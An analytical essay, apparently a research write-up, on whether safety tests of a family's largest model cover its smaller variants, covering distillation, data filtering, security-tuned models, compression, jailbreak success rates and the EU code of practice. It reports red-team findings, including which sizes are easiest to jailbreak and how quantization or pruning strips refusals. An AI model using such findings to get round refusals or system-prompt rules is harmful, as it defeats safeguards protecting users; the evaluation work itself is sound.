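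The earlier CyberGym result also depended on repeated attempts. Google's security agent called 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times before producing one report, and its performance was competitive with the scores that developers had reported for much larger models. Small models are attractive to attackers as well as defenders partly because they are cheap to run repeatedly, so a developer that gives the large and the small model equal numbers of attempts may underestimate what the small one can do for the same money.

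The near-tie in repairing flaws may not have lasted. Google DeepMind's page for the Gemini 4 models lists CWE-bench scores of 58% for Claude Fable 5.1, 67% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 68% for both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. If these scores come from the same version of the test, large general models soon scored well above the small specialist. But the gap is wide enough that the test or the set-up may have changed.

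In all of these cases, the larger models are general ones, corresponding to the 58 and 55 in the invented example. These comparisons show that a large general model's score can't establish that a small model tuned for security is safe. They don't show whether a large Gemini model with the same training would have done better. For a closed family, that question may not matter in practice, because outsiders can't freely retrain the large model. If Google never makes a tuned large version, the small one may be the family's most capable model at hacking.

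Google says it prioritized repairing flaws over exploiting them. The two skills are hard to separate because both begin with finding the flaw. Popa and Flynn report that 3.5 Flash Cyber, working on Google's own systems, also produced a fully reliable exploit that let an attacker run code remotely despite standard protections. Hacking evaluations are meant to detect this kind of ability.

Google doesn't say in its announcement whether either of the two security models reached a critical capability level. It tested ordinary 3.5 Flash for hacking and found it below that level, but the extra training came afterwards, or at least separately. Google says 3.8 Flash Cyber is available only to trusted defenders because it has looser safeguards against hacking requests.

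Those defenders have to meet fairly strict conditions. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation, secure logins for individual users, and a ban on sharing or reselling access. Organisations may give access only to their own security teams and must track how staff use it. In effect, Google treats the security variant as a dangerous model, which makes the missing test result less worrying. Nobody could impose these conditions on a security model with open weights.

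Ordinary 3.8 Flash is a harder case because the public can use it. Google writes that the two 3.8 models share a core, and that "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity" helped drive that core's gains in coding and reasoning. So the general model benefited from security training too. Yet Google DeepMind cleared this model as showing no material increase over 3.7 Flash in hacking or the other relevant domains.

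Both statements can be true if the security training improved general coding and repair much more than attack skills, or if Google counts only a very large gain as material. Google gives no hacking scores for the two models in its account of the safety assessment, so readers can't tell which explanation applies. Ordinary 3.8 Flash has stricter safeguards than the Cyber version, which limit what most users can get from it whatever its underlying ability.

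## Do distillation, different data or extra inputs break the bound?

Models in a family can differ in more than size even before fine-tuning, because a developer may train the small ones by another method, on other text, or to accept other kinds of input. The two gpt-oss models differ in little besides size, while the models in Meta's and Google's families differ in more of these other ways.

### The sizes often have different recipes

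Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B partly by pruning, or cutting parts out of a trained network to make it smaller. It then used distillation to recover the lost performance, with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as teachers. The models were trained on up to 9 trillion tokens from what Meta describes as a "new mix" of public data. The 1B therefore differs in training method and data, as well as size, from the 405B model whose safety results were used to clear it.

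Google DeepMind has changed how it uses distillation between Gemma generations. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the 2B and 9B models are distilled and the 27B is trained from scratch. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), every Gemma 3 model is distilled, including the largest. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the main training "similar" to Gemma 3's and doesn't mention distillation.

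| Family | Distilled in main training | Training tokens, smallest to largest | Inputs that differ by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B, but not 27B | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | None (text only) |
| Gemma 3 | All sizes | 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion | The 1B can't read images |
| Gemma 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Only E2B, E4B and 12B accept audio |

The Gemma 4 models also differ in design. The 26B uses only 3.8 billion parameters at a time, while Google trained the 12B from scratch on a new architecture that uses all of its parameters. The 12B scores slightly higher than the 26B on a hard test of command-line work (18% to 14%), so a larger model isn't always more capable, even within one release.

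### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that did. If the text is "the patient had a fever and a rash", the model learns only that "rash" came next this time.

In distillation, a teacher model reads the same words and produces its own probabilities, perhaps 60% for "cough", 25% for "rash" and 10% for "headache". Training adjusts the student to match the whole list, so it also learns which other words were plausible and how plausible they were. Google's formula for Gemma 2 measures the mismatch at each position as

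$$L_{\text{teacher}} = -\sum_{x} P_T(x)\,\log P_S(x),$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $x$. Training makes this number as small as possible. Many developers combine it with the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{text}}$, which depends only on the token that came next:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the student learns only from the text, and at $\alpha = 1$ only from the teacher.

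A developer can also have the teacher write complete answers and train the student on them as ordinary text. *Pre-trained Summarization Distillation* (2020) contrasts this "sequence-level" method with the word-by-word one. The difference matters for safety because matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internal outputs and usually a shared vocabulary, while collecting answers requires only permission to ask the teacher questions. Google used both methods for Gemma 2, since a larger model wrote most of the answers used in Gemma 2's later training.

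Distillation can make up for a two-and-a-half-fold difference in size. In a Google test, a distilled model with 400 million parameters reached a perplexity of 17, the same as a model with a billion parameters trained from scratch. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text. Google also trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher, and the average score on three benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 67.7 with the teacher.

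### When the teacher belongs to the tested family

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019) describes distillation as a compression technique. If students did no more than copy, they could never surpass their teachers, and a developer that had tested the teacher would have a better argument than one from size:

$$C(\text{student}, d) \le C(\text{teacher}, d) < T.$$

This argument would help Meta. The 70B was a teacher of Llama 3.2 and one of the models in the weapons tests. Muse Spark was Muse Glimmer's teacher and the source of Muse Glimmer's inferred ratings. Meta doesn't use the argument in either model's card.

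But students sometimes outperform their teachers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that some students predicted text better than their teachers. The researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, where a stronger model learns from a weaker one.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, give enough detail to check when it happens. They trained 24 teachers of four sizes on between 10 and 300 billion tokens, and used each one to teach a 1.7B student for 50 billion tokens. The same student trained without a teacher averaged 40.1% on 15 benchmarks. They report each student's gain over that baseline as a percentage, so the students' scores in this table are approximate.

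| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, trained on 30 billion tokens | 37.8% | about 40.6% |
| 1.7B, trained on 50 billion | 39.9% | about 40.7% |
| 1.7B, trained on 300 billion | 43.2% | about 41.8% |
| 8.0B, trained on 300 billion | 46.6% | about 41.2% |

In the same calculation for all 24 teachers, thirteen scored higher than the student did on its own. The taught student stayed below every one of these, though in the closest case by only about 0.4 points. The other eleven teachers scored no higher than the untaught student, and the taught student beat them all, mostly because it would have beaten them even without being taught.

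A student therefore seems not to surpass its teacher when the teacher is clearly stronger than the student would have been without it. This is usually the case when a family's largest model teaches the others. Gemma 2 fits this pattern. Google implies that the 27B model taught the 9B, and the 27B scores 0.3 to 11.6 points higher on all 17 benchmarks for which Google reports both.

These are average scores on ordinary benchmarks, so a student could still outperform its teacher in a field that its own training text covers better. Some of the gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Lu and Liu trained two 3.8B models that differed only in random seed, and the models' scores were 0.7 points apart, about as much as the student gained from a teacher of its own size and training.

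### When a stronger teacher comes from outside

Suppose the danger threshold is 50 on an imaginary scale, and a family's largest model scores 35. The developer trains a small variant on the outputs of another model, which scores 80. The teacher's score may still limit the student's, but that limit is now 80. The small variant could score 55, and testing the largest model, which still scores 35, would not reveal it.

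In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on answers written by its own, much larger R1. A safety test of the largest Qwen or Llama model of that time doesn't measure what these smaller models learned from R1. The relevant test would be one of R1 or of the smaller models themselves.

Gemma 3 is a less obvious case, because even its 27B model was distilled from a teacher. Google doesn't name the teacher, but it is probably a Gemini model, since Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0. If all four sizes had the same teacher, the 27B should still be the most capable. Google DeepMind's results mostly support this. The 27B beats the 12B on nine of ten benchmarks and trails by 0.9 points on the tenth, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document.

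A teacher from outside the family does little to weaken the upper bound if every size learns from it, but the bound may fail if only the small variants do.

The Gemma 3 results also show that such training can help a small model outscore a much larger, older one on some tasks. Google used a new post-training method for the family that combined distillation from a large teacher with reinforcement learning. Gemma 3 4B then scored 75.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 20 points more than Gemma 2 27B, a model nearly seven times its size. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 4.0%, compared with 9.2% for the older model. Google changed too much between the two generations for the gain in mathematics to be attributed to the teacher alone.

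Google's general rule would also be easier to check if Google named the teacher. If the unnamed "more capable model" behind the rule were also Gemma 3's teacher, the distillation research would give the rule some support. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one plausible candidate, scores higher than Gemma 3 27B on all ten benchmarks, by 34 points on SimpleQA but by less than three on the mathematics problems.

### How much of a strong teacher's ability gets through?

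A student model can't learn everything from a much stronger teacher. In Lu and Liu's table, the 8.0B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens scored higher than any other teacher, but its student did worse than one taught by a 1.7B model. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher was about two and a half times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap is in how well the teacher and the student can learn, and that a difference in size is a special case of it.

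The capacity gap is weak grounds for assuming that a dangerous teacher will produce a fairly harmless student. When Google DeepMind compared a small and a large teacher, the small one was better over short training runs and the large one over longer runs. Lu and Liu's student was trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas the smallest Gemma 3 model was trained on 2 trillion, 40 times as many. A teacher that is too strong to be ideal can also still improve the student, as the 8.0B model did.

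Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation never beats ordinary training once both have enough data or computing. A teacher can therefore help a model learn faster, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of that size can learn. In practice, training stops well before that limit, so distillation still makes a difference.

Distillation transfers some abilities more easily than others. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) distilled 1B, 7B and 13B teachers into 1B students at two stages of training. One group of students started from random weights. The other had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and was entering "mid-training", a later phase that uses a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. A moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall in the first group. In the second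 group, it improved reasoning but led to worse factual recall than training on the text alone.

The teacher's confidence explains this. The teacher usually gives one token a high probability on mathematics and instructions, which gives the student a clear target, but it spreads its probabilities more widely on general web text. By the start of mid-training, the student already knew 67% of the facts about which the teacher was most confident and only 5% of those about which it was least confident, so the facts still to be learned were mostly ones the teacher was unsure of. On the hardest of these, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did.

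A distilled variant may therefore come close to its teacher in the step-by-step work that hacking requires, but remain well behind on obscure facts about pathogens. Laboratory procedures are harder to classify, because they are sequences of steps that also depend on details few texts record. The recall tests by He and colleagues used trivia and general questions, not biology.

The weakness in recall isn't permanent either. The researchers devised a method that trains the student on the teacher's predictions only where the teacher is confident, and on the text everywhere else. With the 7B teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered recall by one percentage point. After the usual later training, the students matched ordinarily trained models on recall and still scored 32% higher on reasoning. A developer that adopts this method would get a small model with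 fewer of the gaps that make small models seem safe.

Outsiders can also distil, by training an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers where its terms allow. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence, for example, lets people train other models on Llama's outputs if they distribute the new model under a name that starts with "Llama". An attacker may ignore such terms. An attacker with enough computing power could also train the largest sibling this way, so this is another failure of elicitation, like the fine-tuning problem. But if the developer distils a strong teacher only into the small variant, that variant may be more capable than the flagship, and testing the flagship harder won't help.

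### Different data

The earlier argument that small models have less knowledge assumes that all sizes were trained on similar text. In Google's families the larger models were trained on more text, which supports the upper bound. Gemma 3 27B was trained on seven times as many tokens as the 1B. But for a dangerous subject, the amount of text matters less than whether the text covered that subject.

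O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of different data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of the same size on text with and without material related to biological threats. The models' hazardous knowledge differed according to what had been filtered out, and size can't explain that difference. By contrast, OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini showed no visible difference from halving some biology data, but halving a dataset is a much milder change than trying to remove a subject.

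Clearing a whole family based on its flagship is risky if only the flagship's training data was filtered. Suppose a developer filters that data carefully, and the flagship scores low on a test of pathogen knowledge. The developer then trains a small variant on a newer, unfiltered mix of text. The flagship's low score is due to the filter rather than the model's size, so it isn't an upper bound on the small model's score. The risk is lower if the flagship was trained on all the text and still scored below the threshold, because a smaller variant trained on a filtered part of that text should score lower still.

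Developers rarely publish enough detail to show which situation applies. Meta, for example, doesn't specify how the "new mix" for Llama 3.2 differs from the text used to train Llama 3.1.

A teacher can also pass on things that aren't visible in the training data. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even if the text is unbiased. In 2025 research on "subliminal learning", students acquired a teacher's traits, such as a preference for a particular animal, by training on data it had generated with no apparent connection to those traits, such as lists of numbers. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same underlying model, or a very similar one.

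That condition limits the effect's relevance here, because a 4B and a 27B model normally start from different weights. Pruned models might be an exception, since pruning leaves part of a larger network in place, but it is unclear whether the remaining weights are similar enough. The effect also concerns a model's inclinations, so it gives no reason to think that a list of numbers could teach a student how to grow a virus. Still, it means that inspecting the training data can't fully replace testing the student.

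### Inputs that only the smaller variants accept

A test of the largest model can't cover an input that the model doesn't accept. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 model card lists text and images as inputs for all five sizes, but audio only for the E2B, E4B and 12B. The 26B and 31B can't process audio, so testing them can't show how the smaller models respond to it.

Google's reported safety tests have the same gap. Google found few violations of its content policies at every model size for text and image requests. It doesn't mention spoken requests, so the card gives no evidence about how the three smaller models respond to harmful ones.

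For severe harm, the missing audio tests probably matter little. The models accept at most 30 seconds of sound, and Google built the feature for transcribing and translating speech. An attacker with a useful recording could transcribe it with other software, or with E4B, and give the text to the 31B, which is much better at working with it. The models also produce only text, so they can't imitate anyone's voice. A phone that transcribes intercepted calls offline could help with surveillance, but speech-recognition programs can already do that, and capability thresholds are mainly about mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks.

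The 12B deserves slightly more caution. The two smallest models process sound with a separate component, but the 12B feeds sound almost directly into the main network. Google points out that this lets people fine-tune the whole model in one pass. Someone could therefore train it to interpret sounds other than speech, such as machine noise, which a transcript would not preserve. But it is hard to think of a serious attack that depends on this.

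Image input could add a risk that a text-only test would miss, since a photograph of a failed experiment can show things that are hard to describe in words. In Gemma 3 only the smallest model lacks image input, and in Gemma 4 every size has it, so testing the largest model with photographs would cover this risk for each family. A developer that gives only a small variant a new kind of image input, as Google did with MedGemma 1.5, has to test that variant directly.

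## Do refusals carry over to smaller variants?

The upper-bound assumption concerns what a model can do. Whether it refuses a harmful request depends on its safety training, which can work better on one variant than on another. A family's smallest model may have the least knowledge and still be the most likely to disclose it, the worst at following instructions, or the easiest to jailbreak.

Let $p$ be the chance that a model answers a harmful request and $q$ the usefulness of its answer, on an imaginary scale up to 100. The average help per request is then

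$$H = p \times q.$$

A capability test measures only how much a model's answers would help with a harmful request ($q$), not how often the model answers ($p$). A large model with $q = 80$ that answers 5% of harmful requests gives an average of 4 units of help per request, while a small one with $q = 50$ that answers 20% gives 10. If someone strips the refusals from both, $p$ rises to 1 and the large model gives more help, 80 units to 50.

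### OpenAI's scores for both sizes

OpenAI tested the refusals of both gpt-oss models, using other models to grade the answers. On its older set of forbidden requests, the 120b and the 20b both answered every illicit and violent request safely. OpenAI considers that set too easy to be informative, and built a harder one from longer conversations that resemble real use. On the harder set, the 120b answered 81.7% of the illicit and violent requests safely and the 20b answered 74.4% safely, so the smaller model gave about 40% more unsafe answers. The 20b scored lower than the 120b in eight of the 11 categories.

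The table shows a selection of the results. The first six rows come from the harder set.

| Test (share of safe or correct responses) | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit and violent requests | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Illicit, non-violent requests | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| Users who intend self-harm | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Extremism | 93.2% | 95.1% |
| Personal data | 88.8% | 92.1% |
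| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system prompt | 78.0% | 63.9% |
| Never writing a phrase the developer has banned | 90.9% | 66.1% |
| Keeping a developer's password secret | 100% | 94.6% |

The last four rows test what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system prompt, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever runs the model gives it before the user writes anything, and the developer is whoever builds a product on the model. These rows show some of the largest gaps between the two models. Users got the 20b to write a banned phrase in 34% of attempts, compared with 9% for the 120b.

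The 20b did better than the 120b on extremism, personal data and keeping the system prompt secret. OpenAI gives no margins of error with these scores, so some of the smaller differences between the two models may be chance. OpenAI mostly compares the two with its closed models instead of with each other, and describes both as generally on par with o4-mini in refusing forbidden requests. It notes that the 20b was weaker on illicit and violent requests, where it scored below o4-mini's 84.5% but above GPT-4o's 63.3%. That comparison is useful for someone choosing between OpenAI's models, but the 120b's score would still have overstated how well the 20b refuses these requests.

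### Cisco's test of four gpt-oss models

Cisco, which sells a product for protecting AI systems from attacks like these, tested the two models in 2026 along with their "safeguard" versions. OpenAI made the safeguard models to classify content for moderators, but Cisco tested them in conversation because anyone can deploy them that way. None of the four models had a custom system prompt or an outside filter. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

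| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

Single-message attacks succeeded about twice as often against the 20b model as against the 120b. When the attacker could keep trying over several messages, attacks usually succeeded against both models, and the ratio fell to 1.3. Choosing the smaller model therefore helps an attacker less when they can send several messages.

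All four figures for longer conversations correspond to whole numbers out of 98. If Cisco ran 98 conversations with each model, the 120b failed in 60 and the 20b in 78, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. But these results only weakly support Cisco's claim that size matters more than the safeguard training, because the two had nearly equal effects in longer conversations. The safeguard training raised the 120b's failure rate by about 17 points, while choosing the ordinary 20b instead of the 120b raised it by about 18. Cisco also has a commercial reason to find that no model is safe without added protection, though OpenAI's own scores point in the same direction.

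### Does the pattern hold in other families?

In the Llama 3.2 card, Meta warns about the "different alignment profile" of systems using smaller models but gives no refusal rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* had earlier reported that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety examples in its training than the 70B to become comparably safe.

Outside Meta, the most extensive evidence comes from *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), which tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters from 15 families. It put 70 harmful questions to each model in 12 ways, including asking directly, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. Across the 59 models, size had almost no relation to the average success of the attacks (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

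That correlation mixes families with very different safety training. Comparisons within a family are more relevant to deciding whether the whole family is safe, and in these the direction of the difference varies. Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, of 12B and 14B, which allow comparisons across a wider range of sizes in two families.

| Family | Size | Harmful answers when asked directly | Average over all 12 methods |
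|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| | 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 12.9% | 20.1% |
| | 1B | 22.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| | 1.7B | 24.3% | 50.4% |
| | 4B | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| | 14B | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6B | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| | 12B | 18.6% | 51.4% |

The smaller model was harder to attack in the Llama and Gemma pairs but far easier in StableLM. Wang and colleagues conclude that small models are more vulnerable than large ones to plain harmful requests, but that conclusion depends heavily on StableLM, because Qwen's 4B and 14B models differ by only two questions out of 70.

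A small model can also resist an attack because it doesn't understand the attack. Among the 59 models, larger ones were significantly easier to break with two of the more elaborate attacks, and the families that seemed most resistant to complicated prompts gave the least relevant answers. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports a similar result for models that reason in writing before they answer. The smallest model in each family was the most robust to a harmful question planted in its reasoning. Such resistance could disappear in the next generation, when a model of the same size understands more.

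Even when an attack works, the answer may be of little use. In the weakest families, answers were often repetitive or generic, while the two larger models gave varied and logically ordered ones. So a small model can have a high $p$ but a very low $q$. The questions mostly covered everyday misuse such as fraud, malware and financial advice, so the percentages don't measure help with a biological weapon.

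Training often mattered more than size. MiniCPM, a 2B model, gave harmful answers to 18.6% of direct requests before an extra round of training on preferred answers and 45.7% after it. Distillation can have a similar effect, since a student model can evidently learn a teacher's way of solving problems without learning to refuse well. Attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time on average against a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compared with 6.7% and 1.6% against two other models of the same size whose training examples included reasoning about safety.

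In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B, 18.4% on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and 62.0% on Mistral 7B, a model from another developer. Taken with the earlier result, the 3B looks easier to break than both the 1B and the 8B. This ordering is tentative because the two studies used different attacks, but it is a good reason not to assume that refusals change steadily with size.

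### What compression does to refusals

Many people who run a small model use a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the developer. Compression can weaken refusals while leaving ordinary answers about as good as before, so checking answer quality may not reveal the change.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and compression format, covering six models from four families. In nine of them, the quality score fell by less than two points or rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for storing each weight in about four bits. The table gives the change in refusals, in percentage points, for three of the models.

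| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 | −12.3 |

The 1B model's refusal rate fell about three times as much as the 3B model's. One pair doesn't establish that smaller models are generally more fragile, but testing only the larger model would miss this kind of difference. Formats that keep five or more bits per weight changed refusal rates by less than three points.

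Kadadekar, an independent researcher, relied on AI models to judge the answers. The quality score is also questionable, since it rose by about eight points when the 1B model was compressed, and compression rarely improves a model. The evidence that refusals were lost is stronger, because a second AI judge from another company confirmed all the dangerous cases.

Wang and colleagues instead found that compressing Qwen2.5 models made them slightly harder to attack. Part of the conflict may arise because they counted harmful answers, whereas Kadadekar counted refusals. A damaged model that answers with nonsense scores well on the first measure and badly on the second, and Kadadekar did find that Qwen2.5 1.5B lost quality and safety together in both four-bit formats. Results also vary by family and method. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate four-bit compression preserved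 or improved a model's trustworthiness, but *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision and wrote it after four-bit compression, with no attempt to trick it.

Pruning seems to do more damage to refusals. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), small models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts, depending on the family, but only between 29% and 51% after whole layers were removed. Retraining to recover lost ability did not always bring the refusals back. One Qwen model originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning, retraining with safety examples restored both kinds of refusal, while retraining without them left the model refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*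 (2026) finds that refusals in these models, which read images as well as text, deteriorated sharply when pruning went from 30% to 50% of the weights, and that four-bit compression preserved them better.

Developers can repair or avoid this damage. Meta pruned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, then gave them several rounds of safety and helpfulness training. It also released two compressed versions of each size and retrained one of them on the original post-training data, but it publishes no refusal rates for either version. OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss with most of the weights already compressed, so the model received its safety training in the format people download. Neither precaution applies to copies that outsiders compress further.

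### Do refusals matter if anyone can remove them?

An obvious objection to all these results is that an attacker can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model of any size, as OpenAI did with the 120b. A gap of a few points between sizes would then be irrelevant.

The reply is largely right about severe misuse, because someone planning a biological attack has a strong reason to remove the refusals or find a copy without them. In the earlier formula, $p$ is then close to 1 for both models, so the comparison depends on $q$. A good refusal score should therefore count for very little when a developer decides whether an open model's weapons or hacking risk is acceptable, and a poor score doesn't show that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

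Refusals matter for closed models. Users of Gemini Flash don't have its weights and can't alter it outside Google's control, so its refusals, together with Google's filters and monitoring, limit what most of them can get. If a closed model is near or above a threshold, those protections are part of the case for releasing it, but Pro's refusal rate is no evidence that Flash refuses as reliably.

Most people use an open-weight model more or less as they find it, even though an expert could remove its refusals. A person in crisis who asks a chatbot about self-harm is unlikely to look for a copy without refusals. On OpenAI's harder test, the 20b model gave unsafe answers in 10.7% of conversations with users who intended self-harm, compared with 5.0% for the 120b model. A teenager using an app built on the smaller model is exposed to the higher rate.

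Companies that build products on small models face a related problem, because the rules they give the model are also instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys simple instructions that a program can check, Meta reports 59.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, 77.4% for the 3B and 80.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Its two compressed versions of the 1B score 58.4% and 55.6%. A shop that tells its assistant never to promise a refund would have more trouble enforcing that rule with the 1B than with the larger models. OpenAI warns that developers may be less able to block jailbreaks through the system message with gpt-oss than with o4-mini, but notes that they can fine-tune either gpt-oss model to be more robust.

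They can also add a filter, though this is harder on a phone than on a server. For Llama 3.2, Meta recommends a small one called Llama Guard 3-1B. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their 59 models, it cut the success rate of most attacks by about half, but that of one of the more effective attacks by only 2%. Meta reports better results for the larger 8B version, which removed 86% of violations in English but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused. Meta measured this on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, so the figures don't show how well the filter works on answers from a 1B model.

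## What do laws and company frameworks require?

The European Union has the most detailed official rule on when a developer may extend one model's safety result to another. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, published a code of practice for meeting them. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks, allows a developer to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

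Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as guidance that creates no new obligations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed still has the legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

### The test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The developer first needs a "safe reference model". Normally this model must have passed the developer's full risk assessment, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must have received its report. A model released before the code's publication can also qualify, even without this assessment. In either case, the developer must know the model well, which the code presumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

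The developer then compares the new model with the reference, separately for each risk, such as weapons or hacking. The new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on "light-weight" benchmarks, both of general ability and of ability in the risky field. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
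- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The condition on scores amounts to

$$S_b(\text{new}) \le S_b(\text{reference}) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every benchmark } b,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a negligible margin of error. This is the upper-bound assumption with a measurement added. Meta's statement that its small Llama 3.2 models are "less capable" would not be enough, because the developer has to run the benchmarks on the new model itself, including some in the dangerous field. Where the measurements are uncertain, it also has to leave a wide enough safety margin.

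The rule is weakest when the reference is an old model. Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, so a developer could in principle use it as a reference without the assessment that a newer model would need. It is also unclear how hard developers must try to elicit capabilities on the benchmarks. The word "light-weight" suggests quick automated tests, but the code places the benchmarks under the same measure as the main evaluations, where testers must elicit capabilities as well as attackers could.

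### Which duties fall away

| Duty | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before release | Remains, but the developer needn't repeat work that is still appropriate |
| Send a report to the AI Office | Remains, and must justify how both models meet the conditions |
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Falls away for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Falls away for that risk |
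| Update the report every six months (most capable models only) | Falls away if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report | Falls away |

The AI Office therefore still receives a safety argument for the smaller model, but the public may not. This matters most for a closed model, because outside evaluators lose their guaranteed access to it, including any version without refusals. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model.

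A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. This deadline is workable for a closed model, because the company can restrict access in the meantime, but it leaves plenty of time for copies of an open model to spread.

### Applying the test to an invented family

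Suppose a developer makes two open-weight models, Large and Small, and two further versions of Small, one trained on biology and the other on answers from a stronger model outside the family. The benchmarks have a margin of error of two points.

| Test | Large | Small | Small, tuned for biology | Small, taught by an outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Weapons-related biology | 60 | 48 | 66 | 52 |
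| Hacking | 40 | 41 | 39 | 49 |

The developer fully assesses Large, finds its risks acceptable and sends the report to the AI Office. Large can now serve as the reference.

Next the developer considers how someone might misuse Small. Attackers can already download Large and remove its refusals, so Small creates no obviously new route to harm, although more people can run it. If Large were closed, an attacker could use Small without the filters and monitoring that protect Large. That looks like a materially different scenario, so Small would probably not qualify, however low its scores.

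Small scores lower than Large in general knowledge and biology. It scores one point higher in hacking, but that difference is within the margin of error, so it passes there too.

The developer also has to consider any differences it knows about. For example, Small might refuse fewer harmful requests. This could disqualify Small if the developer judged Large acceptable partly because Large refuses reliably. If the developer instead assumed that attackers would remove the refusals anyway, the difference matters much less for severe risks.

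The version tuned for biology scores six points above Large in that field. The gap is larger than measurement error, and the developer would struggle to call it minor. The developer therefore cannot extend Large's safety result for biological risk to this version, which needs an independent evaluation. It can still extend the result for hacking. The developer could also tune Large in the same way, assess it fully and use it as a new reference model.

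Distillation alone doesn't disqualify a model. A student model that learned only from Large and scored below it on every test could qualify easily. The version taught by an outside model fails because it scored 49 on hacking, while Large scored 40. Even if it had scored 40, the developer would know it had learned from a stronger teacher and would have to ask whether this could have increased the risk in a way the benchmarks missed.

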